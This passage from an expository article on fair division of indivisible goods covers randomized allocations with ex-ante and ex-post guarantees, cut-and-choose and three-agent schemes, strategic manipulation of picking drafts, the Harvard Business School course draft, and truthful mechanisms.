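In the second outcome, Alice values her own bundle at only 3, but she would value Bob's at 4 even without one of his goods. Reducing the number of outcomes does not help, because no other probabilities for these two outcomes give both agents 4.5 on average. But round robin in random order would give the same averages, with one agent getting 5 and the other 4 every time, and every outcome would be EF1. A group whose goods are fairly similar in value therefore has little reason to use the more elaborate procedure.

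Babaioff and colleagues also built a lottery in which every outcome is EF1 and gives each agent at least *n*/(2*n* − 1) of her TPS. In expectation, however, it guarantees her only that fraction of her proportional share. They left open whether a lottery can guarantee each agent her full proportional share in expectation while every outcome is EF1 and gives her a constant fraction of her TPS.

### The gap to the best single allocation

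According to Feige, half of the MMS was still the best known guarantee for a fully proportional lottery with any number of agents in September 2026. Progress has been faster without the proportionality requirement. The best known fraction was slightly above 3/4 when Babaioff and colleagues published their lottery, and it then rose to 10/13. *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* raised it to 7/9, with a computer-checked proof. For three agents, Babaioff and Frosh have narrowed the gap using a proportional lottery that guarantees 9/10 of the MMS.

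The 7/9 method does not carry over directly because it gives an agent a bundle once she values it at 7/9 of her MMS, regardless of what she can expect on average. Feige's random first stage can be added to any such method without weakening its guarantee on outcomes. With the 7/9 method, his general bound ensures that each agent's expected value is also at least a quarter of her proportional share. This is an improvement when there are fewer goods than agents, because the MMS then guarantees nothing. But agents with equal claims could reasonably object to a lottery that guarantees them only a quarter of the value they would expect from an equal chance at every good.

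Very large groups can do better if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) proves that a proportional lottery can give each agent her full MMS with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows. This probability applies to each agent separately, so some agents may still get less than their MMS in any given outcome. With the constants in the theorem, the result applies only to groups of more than seven million agents, and at that size the guaranteed probability is one half.

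Their other lottery has a guarantee that holds in every outcome, but it is based on a lower share, the *1-out-of-d* MMS. To find this share, an agent splits the goods into *d* bundles instead of *n* and takes the value of the worst. Ezra and Garbuz show that the proportion by which *d* needs to exceed *n* shrinks toward zero as the group grows. Even so, this share can be far below the MMS. If there are *n* equal goods, adding one bundle leaves a bundle empty, so the share falls to zero. With the nine large goods and ten small ones, adding one bundle means the small goods must be split between two bundles, and the agent's share falls from 10 to about 5. With nine extra bundles, each small good is in a bundle by itself, and the share is about 1.

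## Can roles be drawn at random in procedures other than picking?

A group can draw roles at random in any procedure that treats its participants differently, and every outcome keeps the procedure's guarantees for each role. Fair chances need a separate proof, because the counting argument for picking sequences relies on agents taking one good at a time. For two or three agents with additive valuations, drawing at random who cuts and who chooses gives each agent her proportional share in expectation and at least nine tenths of her MMS in every outcome. The known guarantees are weaker for larger groups and for non-additive valuations.

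### One agent cuts and the other chooses

If all agents have the same valuation, they can draw lots for the bundles of an MMS split. Kavitha, Panchapakesan and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings*, point out that every outcome is also EFX, even if the valuation is not additive, when the split makes the worst bundle as valuable as possible, then the next worst, and prefers bundles with more goods when values tie.

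Two agents with different valuations can use cut-and-choose, which always gives both their full MMS. Babaioff and Frosh trace the idea to Hesiod's *Theogony*, written nearly 2,800 years ago, in which Prometheus divides a sacrificed animal into two portions and Zeus chooses. Only the chooser is guaranteed at least half the total value by his own valuation, so a coin toss should decide who cuts.

Suppose Alice values goods *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* at 7, 5, 4 and 1, and Bob values them at 4, 6, 5 and 2. Each would cut the goods as evenly as possible.

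| Cutter | Bundles | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | *a*, *d* and *b*, *c* | *a*, *d*, worth 8 to her | *b*, *c*, worth 11 to him |
| Bob | *a*, *c* and *b*, *d* | *a*, *c*, worth 11 to her | *b*, *d*, worth 8 to him |

Both expect 9.5, while half of the total is 8.5. The average can never fall below half. To see why, let *V* be Alice's value for all the goods.

1. When Alice cuts, she gets at least the smaller bundle of her most even cut, which is worth exactly her MMS.
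2. When Bob cuts, the smaller of his bundles is worth at most her MMS to her, because no cut has a more valuable smaller bundle. The larger one is therefore worth at least *V* − MMS, and she takes it.
3. Her average is at least half of MMS + (*V* − MMS), which is *V*/2.

With two agents, this also makes the lottery envy-free ex-ante. Each outcome is also EFX. If Alice could remove a good she values from the larger bundle and still prefer the rest to the smaller bundle, she could have made her cut more even by moving that good to the smaller bundle.

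### When the most even cut is too hard to find

Finding the most even cut is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Forty goods can be cut in about 550 billion ways. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and Babaioff and Frosh note that exact cuts are easy to compute when the values are whole numbers of moderate size. Two heirs who each spread 100 points over the goods could therefore compute their cuts easily.

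For other values, efficient methods can find a cut whose smaller bundle is worth at least 1 − ε of the agent's MMS, for any chosen ε above zero. Babaioff and Frosh show that using such a cut unmodified can break both envy guarantees. Suppose both agents value the four goods at 7, 5, 4 and 1. Bob finds the best cut, with bundles worth 8 and 9, but Alice's program stops at a cut with bundles worth 7 and 10. She gets 7 when she cuts and 9 when he does, for an average of 8, which is less than half the total value of 17. When she cuts, the outcome also fails EFX, because Bob's bundle would still be worth 9 to her without the good worth 1.

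The solution adapts an algorithm from *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Allocation of Indivisible and Mixed Goods* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024). Each agent first evens out her own cut. As long as the larger bundle would still be worth more than the smaller one without some good, she moves that good to the smaller bundle. Alice would move the good worth 1, leaving bundles worth 8 and 9. The agents then compare cuts. If Bob's cut is more even than Alice's by her own valuation, she adopts it and evens it out further if she can. Bob does the same with her cut, using his own valuation. If the agents ever prefer different bundles of the same cut, each takes the preferred bundle without a coin toss.

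When neither agent wants to adopt the other's cut, the averaging argument still works, because Step 2 requires only that Alice's cut be at least as even as Bob's by her valuation, even if it isn't the best possible. The changes never make an agent's smaller bundle less valuable to her, so Babaioff and Frosh can start from cuts that secure 1 − ε of the MMS and keep that guarantee along with ex-ante envy-freeness and EFX. They also found that the algorithm of Bu and colleagues can guarantee no more than 17/20 of the MMS without such a starting point.

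Bu and colleagues extended the two-agent method to collections that include something divisible, such as money. They treat the divisible part as one more indivisible good and run the algorithm. If that good is in the bundle the cutter values more, she can move part of it to the other bundle until she values the two equally.

Roles can also be drawn at random in procedures other than cut-and-choose. Garg and Sharma (2024), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness of the Envy-Cycle-Elimination Algorithm*, build two allocations and toss a coin to choose one. They go through the goods from most to least valuable, giving each good to one agent in the first allocation and to the other agent in the second. In each allocation, the good goes to an agent whom nobody envies, and the two agents swap bundles if both would gain. Without the swaps, each agent would receive every good in exactly one of the two allocations,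 so the values of her two bundles would add up to her value for all the goods. Swaps can only raise that total, so on average she gets at least half of her value for all the goods. Every outcome is EFX and gives each agent at least 4/5 of her MMS. The method takes little more time than sorting the goods, and when there are thousands of goods, that speed may matter more than the last few per cent of the MMS.

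### Three agents and six allocations

For three agents, Babaioff and Frosh use the roles of *divider*, *subdivider* and *chooser*. The roles can be assigned to the agents in six ways, each of which produces one allocation. A die roll selects one of the six.

Suppose Alice is the divider, and the agents value six goods as follows.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
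| Alice | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Carol | 11 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Alice splits the goods into three bundles that each meet her MMS of 11: {*a*, *f*}, {*b*, *e*} and {*c*, *d*}. Bob and Carol both like {*a*, *f*} best, so they cannot each take a favourite and leave Alice the third bundle. One of them therefore becomes the subdivider, who combines {*a*, *f*} with one of the other bundles and divides the four goods into two new bundles. The subdivider chooses the combination and the division that make the less valuable new bundle worth as much as possible.

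| Subdivider | New bundles | Chooser gets | Subdivider gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | {*a*, *e*} and {*b*, *f*} | Carol: {*a*, *e*}, worth 14 | Bob: {*b*, *f*}, worth 14 | {*c*, *d*}, worth 11 |
| Carol | {*a*, *d*} and {*c*, *f*} | Bob: {*a*, *d*}, worth 15 | Carol: {*c*, *f*}, worth 13 | {*b*, *e*}, worth 12 |

In both outcomes, the chooser takes the better of the two new bundles, the subdivider keeps the other, and Alice gets the untouched bundle from her split. If the chooser had preferred the untouched bundle to both new ones, a second cut would have been unnecessary. The subdivider would have taken {*a*, *f*}, the chooser the untouched bundle, and Alice the third. The other four allocations come from splits by Bob and Carol.

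To see why the lottery is proportional, let *V* again be Alice's value for all the goods.

1. She divides in two of the six allocations and gets at least her MMS each time.
2. In the pair where Bob divides, she is once the subdivider and once the chooser. As subdivider, she gets at least *p*, the value of the smaller bundle in the cut she proposed.
3. As chooser, she faces three bundles: the two that Carol cut and the one that Carol left alone. She takes the best of them, worth *x*. Call the values of the other new bundle and the untouched one *y* and *z*.
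4. The smaller of *y* and *z* is at most her MMS, since it is the worst bundle of a three-way split. The larger is at most *p*. Alice could have proposed Carol's cut herself, so *p* is at least *y*. She could also have combined her favourite of Bob's bundles with the untouched one and then separated them again, so *p* is at least *z*.
5. So *y* + *z* ≤ MMS + *p*. Because *x* = *V* − *y* − *z*, her total for the pair is *p* + *x* ≥ *V* − MMS.
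6. The pair where Carol divides gives her at least the same. Her total over all six allocations is at least 2 × MMS + 2 × (*V* − MMS) = 2*V*, so her average is at least *V*/3.

When the agents need no second cut, Alice gets her favourite bundle of some three-way split in both allocations of the pair. Twice the value of her favourite bundle is at least the combined value of her best two, so her total is again at least *V* − MMS.

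### What each of the three roles guarantees

The chooser takes the best of three bundles, so she gets at least her proportional share. The divider gets at least her MMS. Only the subdivider can get less than her MMS, because her own best split may mix items from all three of the divider's bundles, and the two she may recombine might not divide evenly. Babaioff and Frosh use an analysis by Feige and Norkin to show that she still gets at least 9/10 of it. Each agent therefore falls below her MMS with probability at most 1/3.

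The subdivider is also *EFX-satisfied*, meaning that removing any one good from another agent's bundle would end any envy she has of that agent. This holds for the chooser because the subdivider made the new cut as even as she could. She doesn't envy the divider at all, because *p* is at least *z* for the bundle she left alone too. Babaioff and Frosh turn this into a general standard, which an allocation meets if every agent either gets her MMS or is EFX-satisfied.

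They defend the standard with a case in which one agent gets a good worth 100 to her, while another gets goods worth 101 and 2. She would envy that agent even if the good worth 2 were removed, so the allocation is not EFX. But her MMS is only 2, so it is hard to feel that she has been wronged. The standard can also be met where the others cannot. An exhaustive computer search of the three-agent example that has no EFX allocation found no allocation that gives everyone her MMS either, but it did find one that meets the combined standard.

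The divider has a weaker guarantee about envy, called *epistemic EFX*. It requires only that some division of the remaining goods between the other two agents would leave her EFX-satisfied. Her original split provides such a division, since it always contains the bundle she receives. But an agent who can see the real bundles may not find this reassuring. If Bob had cut *a*, *b*, *e* and *f* into {*f*} and {*a*, *b*, *e*}, Alice's bundle would be worth 11 to her, while another agent's would be worth 22, or 18 with *e* removed.

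The guarantee of 9/10 is close to the limit. Feige, Sapir and Tauber constructed a case with three agents in which no allocation gives everyone more than 39/40 of her MMS, whatever her chances beforehand. Only one agent falls short in that case, and any improvement for her means an equal loss for another agent. The best fraction proved achievable for a single allocation is 11/12, or about 92%, so the guarantee with proportional chances is less than two percentage points below the best one known without them.

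The construction needs exact MMS splits, so it faces the same computational problem as cut-and-choose. Babaioff and Frosh give two versions that can be computed efficiently, both of which guarantee 9/10 − ε of the MMS. The first keeps epistemic EFX but guarantees only 1 − ε of the proportional share in expectation. The second guarantees the full proportional share in expectation but gives up epistemic EFX. For three heirs with the same tastes, the second seems preferable, because if one heir expected less than the proportional share, another could expect more.

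Making an algorithm's free choices at random is not enough to obtain such results. Garg and Sharma tried several natural ways to randomise a well-known algorithm whose outcomes are all epistemic EFX and give everyone at least 2/3 of her MMS. None of the randomised versions guaranteed proportional chances with three agents.

### Drawing a favoured group

*Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share* (Akrami, Garg and Taki, 2023) uses just two roles, favoured and ordinary, for any number of agents. Every ordinary agent gets at least 3/4 of her MMS, and every favoured agent gets at least a higher fraction, β. The organiser can choose any agents to be favoured, as long as they make up at most 2(1 − β)/β of all agents.

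The algorithm assembles bundles and gives each one to an agent as soon as it meets that agent's target, with priority for favoured agents. The limit on the group's size comes from a counting argument about how the algorithm could fail. Suppose the goods run out before Alice, a favoured agent, receives anything. If we scale her valuation so that each of the *n* bundles in her MMS split is worth exactly 1, all the goods together are worth *n* to her.

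Every bundle that went to an ordinary agent was worth less than β to Alice, or she would have had priority. Those that went to favoured agents were worth less than 3β/2 to her on average. If a fraction *p* of the agents are favoured, all the goods together are worth less than

(1 − *p*)*n*β + *pn* × 3β/2 = *n*β(1 + *p*/2).

This contradicts the total of *n* whenever β(1 + *p*/2) ≤ 1, which is the same as *p* ≤ 2(1 − β)/β.

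Since the algorithm works for any favoured group of the permitted size, the organiser can draw the group at random. Each agent then expects at least *p*β + (1 − *p*) × 3/4 of her MMS.

| Target β for favoured agents | Largest favoured group | Expected fraction of the MMS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.775 |
| √3/2, about 0.866 | 31% | 0.786 |
| 0.90 | 22% | 0.783 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.750 |

A higher target helps each favoured agent more but allows fewer agents to be favoured. With the largest *p*, the expected fraction is 17/4 − 2β − 3/(2β). Its maximum is 17/4 − 2√3, slightly more than 0.785, reached when β² = 3/4.

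A later version of the paper, with Sharma as a fourth author, replaces the two groups with a full ranking. The agent with rank *i* gets at least 2*n*/(2*n* + *i* − 1) or 3/4 + 1/(12*n*) of her MMS, whichever is larger. With ten agents, the first is guaranteed her full MMS, the second 95%, the fifth 83% and the last three about 76%. The organiser draws one of *n* rotations of the ranking, so everyone has the same chance of each rank. For ten agents, the average guarantee is about 84%.

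In a very large group, the first two thirds of the ranks contribute 2 ln(4/3), about 0.575, to the average guarantee, and the last third contributes a third of 3/4, or 0.25. A full ranking thus gives an average guarantee of about 0.825, four percentage points higher than the result for two groups. Akrami and colleagues also show that, with this algorithm, no choice of fractions could raise the average guarantee above about 0.863 for a large group.

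These averages are fractions of the MMS, which is zero when there are fewer goods than agents, so they guarantee nothing in that case. The lottery that secures half of the TPS gives full proportionality in expectation, but it guarantees less in each outcome than the random ranking does when the MMS is close to the proportional share. A group that worries most about a bad outcome could reasonably prefer the random ranking, provided there are enough goods for the MMS to be above zero.

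### When values do not add up

The averaging argument for picking sequences can fail when goods are worth more together, as with the pair of shoes earlier, or when they duplicate each other. Suppose Alice can use one laptop, worth 10 to her, and one phone, worth 6, but a second device of either kind adds nothing. She and Bob divide two laptops and two phones under the order 1212, with Alice picking first. She takes a laptop and he takes a phone. If she then takes the good that is worth most by itself, she ends up with two laptops. Under the argument, her floor would be 10 + 6 = 16, but her bundle is worth 10.

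She could take the phone instead because it adds more to her bundle. But then her ranking changes with what she already holds, so there is no fixed list of favourites to divide among the roles. We can therefore no longer add up the values of her picks in step 2, and there is nothing to count in step 3.

The proportional share also becomes a poor standard. Suppose ten agents divide ten laptops and each needs only one. Each agent values the whole collection the same as one laptop, so her proportional share is a tenth of a laptop's value, although her MMS is a whole laptop. A lottery that gives all ten laptops to one agent chosen at random meets the proportional share in expectation. Giving each agent one laptop at random has ten times the expected value, even though each agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting any particular laptop under both lotteries. Rounding a fractional allocation therefore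 no longer preserves expected values automatically.

In *Randomized and Deterministic Maximin-share Approximations for Fractionally Subadditive Valuations*, Akrami, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2023) aim for a fraction of the MMS both before and after the draw. A *fractionally subadditive* valuation works as if the agent had several lists of additive values and used whichever gave the bundle the highest total. For example, someone who will carry out only one of several projects might value a set of tools by the project it helps most.

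Their algorithm first gives a single good to any agent for whom that good is enough. It then caps each remaining agent's value at half of her MMS and looks for the allocation with the highest total of capped values, in which each agent gets all, half or none of each good. Because of the cap, giving more goods to an agent who has already reached half of her MMS does not raise the total. Finally, a lottery assigns the goods that are split in half. Each agent gets at least 1/4 of her MMS in expectation and at least 1/8 in every outcome.

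The same paper also presents a fixed rule that always gives every agent at least 3/13 of her MMS, or about 23%. The lottery's guarantee is only two percentage points higher in expectation, and its worst-case guarantee is only slightly more than half of the fixed rule's. The lottery may do better than these lower bounds, but based on them, an agent has little reason to choose it over the fixed rule.

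### Drawing who trades and who waits

Other procedures for non-additive valuations aim to limit envy. They assign goods in steps and leave many choices open, such as which of several envious agents may trade. Three of these procedures make one such choice at random. In the table, 1/2-EF means that each agent's expected value for her own bundle is at least half her expected value for any other agent's bundle, and 1/2-EFX relaxes the EFX condition by the same factor.

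| What the lottery decides | Valuations | Ex-ante | Ex-post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which circle of agents exchanges bundles | Subadditive | 1/2-EF | EF1 and 1/2-EFX |
| Which envious agent swaps her bundle | Any in which more goods are never worse | 1/2-EF | EFX, with some goods left over |
| Which agent comes last | Subadditive | 1/3-EF | 1/2-EFX |

In the first procedure, Feldman and colleagues begin with one unit of eating, then hand out new goods and carry out circular exchanges. After the first stage, each agent likes her own good at least as much as any unassigned one. Every later good goes to someone whom nobody envies. So if Alice envies Bob at the end and he has at least two goods, she valued Bob's bundle no more than her own before the last good was added to his. She also valued that last good no more than her own bundle. If her valuation is subadditive, Bob's bundle is therefore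 worth at most twice as much to her as her own, which gives 1/2-EFX.

This holds whichever exchanges the agents carry out, but the choice of exchanges affects their chances. Several circles of envy may exist at once, and resolving one can help some agents but not others. Feldman and colleagues found that neither an arbitrary choice nor a uniform draw among the circles limits envy ex-ante. Their procedure takes a group of agents whom nobody outside the group envies and draws circles within it, using probabilities adapted from the theory of Markov chains, which describe random movements between states. They prove that two copies of an agent's random bundle are enough to match anyone else's, which gives the factor of one half.

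With only two subadditive agents, Feldman and colleagues can achieve either the ex-ante or the ex-post guarantee in full. One lottery is envy-free ex-ante and 1/2-EFX ex-post. Another always produces an EFX allocation but is only 2/3-EF ex-ante, which is the best guarantee possible for a lottery whose outcomes are all EFX.

Kavitha and colleagues randomise a different algorithm, which starts with all the goods in a common pool and every agent empty-handed. If an agent prefers part of the pool to her own bundle, the algorithm finds a smallest such part, meaning that nobody would prefer it to her own bundle if any one good were removed. One agent who envies this part takes it and returns her old bundle to the pool. The process ends when nobody envies the pool. Every outcome is EFX, because when an agent takes a bundle, nobody envies any smaller part of it, and each agent's value for her own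 bundle only rises afterwards.

The original algorithm lets any envious agent swap, whereas Kavitha and colleagues draw one of the envious agents uniformly at random. If Alice also envied the set that Bob takes, she had the same chance of getting it. Otherwise, she already had something at least as good. Her expected value for his bundle is therefore at most twice her expected value for her own.

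This procedure also handles goods that are worth more together. With the pair of shoes, the smallest part of the pool that anyone envies is the whole pair, so a coin toss gives both shoes to one agent. However, the procedure can leave any number of goods unassigned. With valuations this general, no constant fractions of EF ex-ante and EFX ex-post can always be achieved together if every good must be assigned, so some goods must be left over.

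To allocate every item under subadditive valuations, Kavitha and colleagues draw one agent at random at the start to come last. She swaps her bundle for part of the pool only when no other agent envies that part, so the others never envy her during the swaps. When the swaps end, she receives the whole pool. The others envy neither her old bundle nor the pool, so by subadditivity each of them values the two together at no more than twice their own bundle. EFX holds exactly between any two of the other agents.

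This has a lower ex-ante guarantee than the exchanges of Feldman and colleagues (1/3 instead of 1/2), but EFX can fail only in comparisons involving one randomly chosen agent. If up to *n* − 1 goods may be left unassigned, a related lottery makes every outcome EFX and gives each agent at least half of her proportional share in expectation.

The loss nearly disappears for a special kind of additive valuation, called *lexicographic*, in which an agent prefers one good to any number of goods she ranks lower. Kavitha and colleagues stop the eating procedure slightly early, after 1 − 1/*n* units of time. A draw then gives each agent a single good, except for one agent, who receives all the remaining goods. Every outcome is EFX and Pareto-optimal, and each agent values her own expected bundle at least 1 − 2/(*n* + 1) times as much as anyone else's, which is 98% for 99 agents.

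## Can agents gain by strategic play, and what has happened in real drafts?

An agent who picks more than once can often gain by leaving her favourite good for later, if she knows that nobody else wants it. This cannot break the guarantees of agents who pick greedily, but it can deprive them of goods they would otherwise have received, and it sometimes leaves the whole group worse off. Students at Harvard Business School played strategically in a real course draft and were mostly worse off for it, but they still did better than they would have under the standard procedure that rewards honesty.

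### When waiting pays

When each agent gets only one pick, greedy picking is the best policy whatever the others do. The items available to an agent depend only on earlier picks, and she has no later turn to plan for. Feige and Huang note that this assumes agents don't collude and care only about their own items. The same reasoning applies to an agent who makes all her picks in a row.

When her turns are spread out, timing matters. Suppose Alice and Bob divide four goods by round robin (1212), with these values.

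| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Bob | 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 20 |

If Alice has role 1 and both pick greedily, she gets *a* and *c*, worth 12 to her, and Bob gets *b* and *d*, worth 13 to him. But Bob likes *a* least, so Alice can safely take *b* first. Bob then takes *c*, and Alice takes *a* on her second turn. This raises her value to 19 and lowers Bob's to 9. Delaying *a* also helps her slightly in role 2. After Bob takes *b*, she can take *c* and then *a* at the end, for 12 instead of 11.

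| | Alice's average over both roles | Bob's average over both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick greedily | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Alice plans ahead, Bob picks greedily | 15.5 | 11 |
| Proportional share | 11 | 10 |

Bob loses 3.5 on average when Alice plans her picks, but he still gets more than his proportional share, because the averaging argument holds however the other agents pick. He also keeps his EF1 guarantee. When Alice gets *a* and *b*, he values her bundle at 11 and his own at 9, but without *b* he would value hers at only 1. Under greedy picking, he would not envy her.

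Alice, however, gives up her guarantee. If Bob takes *a* after all, she gets 11 in role 1 instead of 12.

Round robin can still produce an EF1 allocation when every agent plays strategically. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) cites a result that it does so whenever the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only her own strategy.

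### How a whole group can lose

In the mid-1990s, Harvard Business School began using a draft to allocate elective courses. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied the 2005–06 draft, which gave about 900 second-year students roughly 9,000 places. Each student submitted a ranked list, and a computer picked one course per student in each of ten rounds. The order was random in the first round and reversed after each round, so this was the snake with a uniform draw of roles.

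A student can play this draft strategically if she knows which courses will fill up. She takes her ten favourite courses and lists those that will fill up ahead of those that won't, keeping her true order within each group. Budish and Cantillon prove that this never leaves her worse off than an honest list, provided that the other students' lists stay the same. The incentive to misreport arises when students' tastes overlap only in part, because a student can then safely leave a course for later while others pick different ones. If all students have the same ranking, no course can safely be left for later, and Budish and Cantillon show that honesty is an equilibrium.

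When many students follow such a strategy, popular courses fill sooner. In one of Budish and Cantillon's examples, each student takes two courses. Course *x* has places for 60% of the students, course *y* has places for 80%, and the other courses have room for everyone.

| Share of students | True ranking | Result if everyone is honest | Result in a strategic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | *x*, *y*, others | *x* for certain; *y* with probability 33% | Both 66%; only *x* 20%; only *y* 14% |
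| 40% | *y*, *x*, others | *y* for certain; *x* with probability 75% | Both 66%; only *x* 20%; only *y* 14% |
| 30% | *y*, others | *y* for certain | *y* with probability 80% |

In the strategic equilibrium, the first group lists *y* first and hopes to get *x* in the second round. This hurts the other two groups and can hurt the first group as well. If its members value both courses together at 4, *x* with some other course at 3.4, and *y* with some other course at 0.8, they average 3.6 when everyone is honest but about 3.43 in the equilibrium. No single student gains by returning to an honest list, because *y* now fills in the first round and she would get only 3.4.

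The outcome can also be wasteful. A student in the first group may get *y* without *x* while one in the second gets *x* without *y*, and both would prefer to swap.

### What the Harvard students did

Budish and Cantillon could compare the courses students wanted with the ones they submitted. In early May the school had asked students to name their five favourite courses, and the answers did not affect their own places. Of the students who answered, 456 also took part in the real draft in July. Between the survey and the draft, a compulsory trial run showed everyone which courses were oversubscribed.

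For 41 of 83 courses, the July rankings differed significantly from the May poll. Students had moved the most oversubscribed courses up their lists and many courses with spare places down. In a survey the following January, the rankings differed from those in May for only 16% of courses. If students had changed their July rankings because they had learned more about the courses, the changes should have lasted. The January survey had only 163 respondents, which makes differences harder to detect, but the direction of the July changes also fits strategic play. By the researchers' test, 82% of the students submitted lists consistent with a best response to the others, and most of the rest had probably changed their minds about a course.

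Half of students had one of the two most popular courses as their true first choice, but 68% listed one of them first. About a quarter of the places in these courses therefore went to students who preferred something else. The average time to fill the 12 courses in highest demand fell from 3.8 rounds to 2.6.

Budish and Cantillon then searched for swaps that would have helped everyone involved. On average, such swaps could have moved 15% of places and involved 84% of students. Stricter tests of whether a student wanted the swap reduced the figure to 6% of places. That is still a lot, because the procedure would have left no such one-for-one swaps if everyone had been honest.

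The table gives the final estimates from Budish and Cantillon's *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"* (2011). The last column is for random serial dictatorship, in which each student takes all ten courses in a single turn.

| | Draft with honest lists | Draft with actual lists | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 82.2% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
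| Average rank of the courses received (5.5 is the best possible) | 7.66 | 7.99 | 8.74 |
| Students who get all ten favourites | 1.5% | 2.2% | 29.7% |

The first column comes from a simulation that needed fuller rankings than the researchers had. They filled in the order below each student's five favourites from the July lists, so they probably underestimated the misreporting. The losses also varied between students. In the 2010 version of the study, 45% of students were better off under honest play however they valued the courses, about 5% were better off under strategic play, and for nearly all the others it depended on exactly how much they valued each course.

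### Why honesty did not make dictatorship better

Random serial dictatorship gives students no reason to lie, since each makes all her picks in one turn. It also leaves no swaps that would help everyone involved. Yet it did worse than the manipulated draft on the first two measures in the table. Even if students were risk-neutral and cared only about the average rank of their courses, 81% of them would prefer the draft, so risk aversion isn't needed to explain this result.

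Budish and Cantillon attribute the problem to what they call callousness. A student early in the order takes her tenth choice before others have had their first, though that course may matter little to her and a great deal to someone further back.

The draft makes better use of differences in taste than the dictatorship does. In their smallest example, two students with random, independent rankings choose from four courses with one place each. Averaged over the two roles, a student gets her favourite course with probability 3/4 under the dictatorship (order 1122) and 7/8 under the draft (order 1221). With many students who each take ten courses, and just enough places for them, the probabilities are about 50% and 95%.

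Budish and Cantillon also designed a *proxy draft*, in which a computer picks strategically on students' behalf. Students report their rankings, and the computer draws the order and calculates when each course will fill. It then goes through each student's courses from best to worst, reserving for each course the latest of her free turns at which it will still be available. This leaves her early turns for courses that fill quickly. In a large group, one student's report hardly affects when courses fill, so she can do no better than report honestly. In simulations with the Harvard data, 60% of students got a better average rank under the proxy draft than under the actual one, and 39% got a worse one. The proxy draft did slightly worse than a draft in which everyone was honest.

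At the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, an experiment led to a different course-allocation procedure, as Budish and Kessler (2017) report in *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*

### Housing and basketball

The Israeli housing programme, Mechir Lamishtaken, avoids the problem of timing because each household chooses only one home. A household also can't use its choice to improve its place in the queue, because it chooses after the draw.

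The draft of the National Basketball Association (NBA) uses a different preliminary stage. In 2022, Feige and Huang described it as a case of unequal entitlements, because teams with poor results in the previous season have a stronger claim to new players. A lottery weighted in their favour decides who gets the first four picks, and past results decide the rest of the order.

A team can manipulate the preliminary stage because its entitlement depends on its own results. Soebbing, Humphreys and Mason note that the chance to pick first gives teams an incentive to lose games on purpose, and they study how teams behave after elimination from the playoff race. A lottery weakens this incentive because a worse record improves a team's odds of an early pick but does not guarantee one. A uniform draw would remove the incentive, but it would also remove the advantage that the draft is meant to give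 weak teams.

### Fixed rules that reward honesty

A rule is *truthful*, or strategyproof, if no agent can gain by misreporting her values, whatever the others report. Cut-and-choose is not truthful. Suppose Alice values three goods at 6, 4 and 2, while Bob values them at 1, 1 and 10. If Alice cuts honestly, she puts the first good in one bundle and the other two in a second. Bob takes the second bundle, and she gets 6. If she knows his values, she can put the first two goods together. Bob still takes the bundle with the third good, and she gets 10.

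One truthful rule for two agents gives Alice her favourite good and Bob everything else. Its picking sequence is 1222…, so neither agent can gain by leaving a good for a later pick. Bob always gets his MMS, since losing one good leaves at least one bundle of his best split intact. With an even number *m* of goods, Alice is sure of only 2/*m* of her MMS, because the smaller bundle of her best split contains at most half the goods, each worth no more than her favourite. For example, if ten goods are all worth the same, she gets one good, but her MMS is worth five.

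*On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2016) proved that no truthful rule for two agents can guarantee more than half of the MMS once there are four goods, and that the limit falls as goods are added. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) described every truthful rule for two agents that hands out all the goods. Each such rule lets agents choose from fixed menus of bundles and sometimes offers them an exchange of fixed sets, which takes place only if both gain.

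In the proof, an agent controls a good if she can make a report that guarantees she gets it, whatever the other agent reports. Under a truthful rule, each good is controlled by one of the agents. A fair rule cannot let one agent secure two goods at once, because those might be the only two goods either agent wants. This restricts the menus so much that 2/*m* is the best possible guarantee for an even number of goods.

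Giving both agents a choice does not help. Suppose Alice picks one good from a set of five and Bob gets the other four, while Bob picks one good from a second set of five and Alice gets the rest. If Alice values each good in the first set at 1, one good in the second set at 5 and the others at 0, her MMS is 5. But Bob may take the good she values at 5, which leaves her with 1, again a fifth of her MMS.

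Truthful fixed rules do no better on envy. Sun and Chen (2024), in *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency*, recall that no truthful fixed rule can guarantee EF1 with two agents and five goods. Bu and Tao note that, with enough goods, no such rule can limit envy to any set number of goods.

These limits also apply ex-post to any lottery that gives agents no reason to lie even if they know the draw in advance, because each possible draw must then select a truthful fixed rule. Tossing a coin for the two roles in 1222… makes the chances fair, but with ten equal goods, one agent still gets only one good.

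### Honesty that pays on average

A lottery is *truthful in expectation* if an honest report gives an agent the highest expected value, even though she may regret it after the draw. This is much easier to achieve. If every agent has an equal chance of every good whatever the agents report, no report can change anyone's expected value. The reports can still determine which goods an agent receives together, and so how fair the outcomes are.

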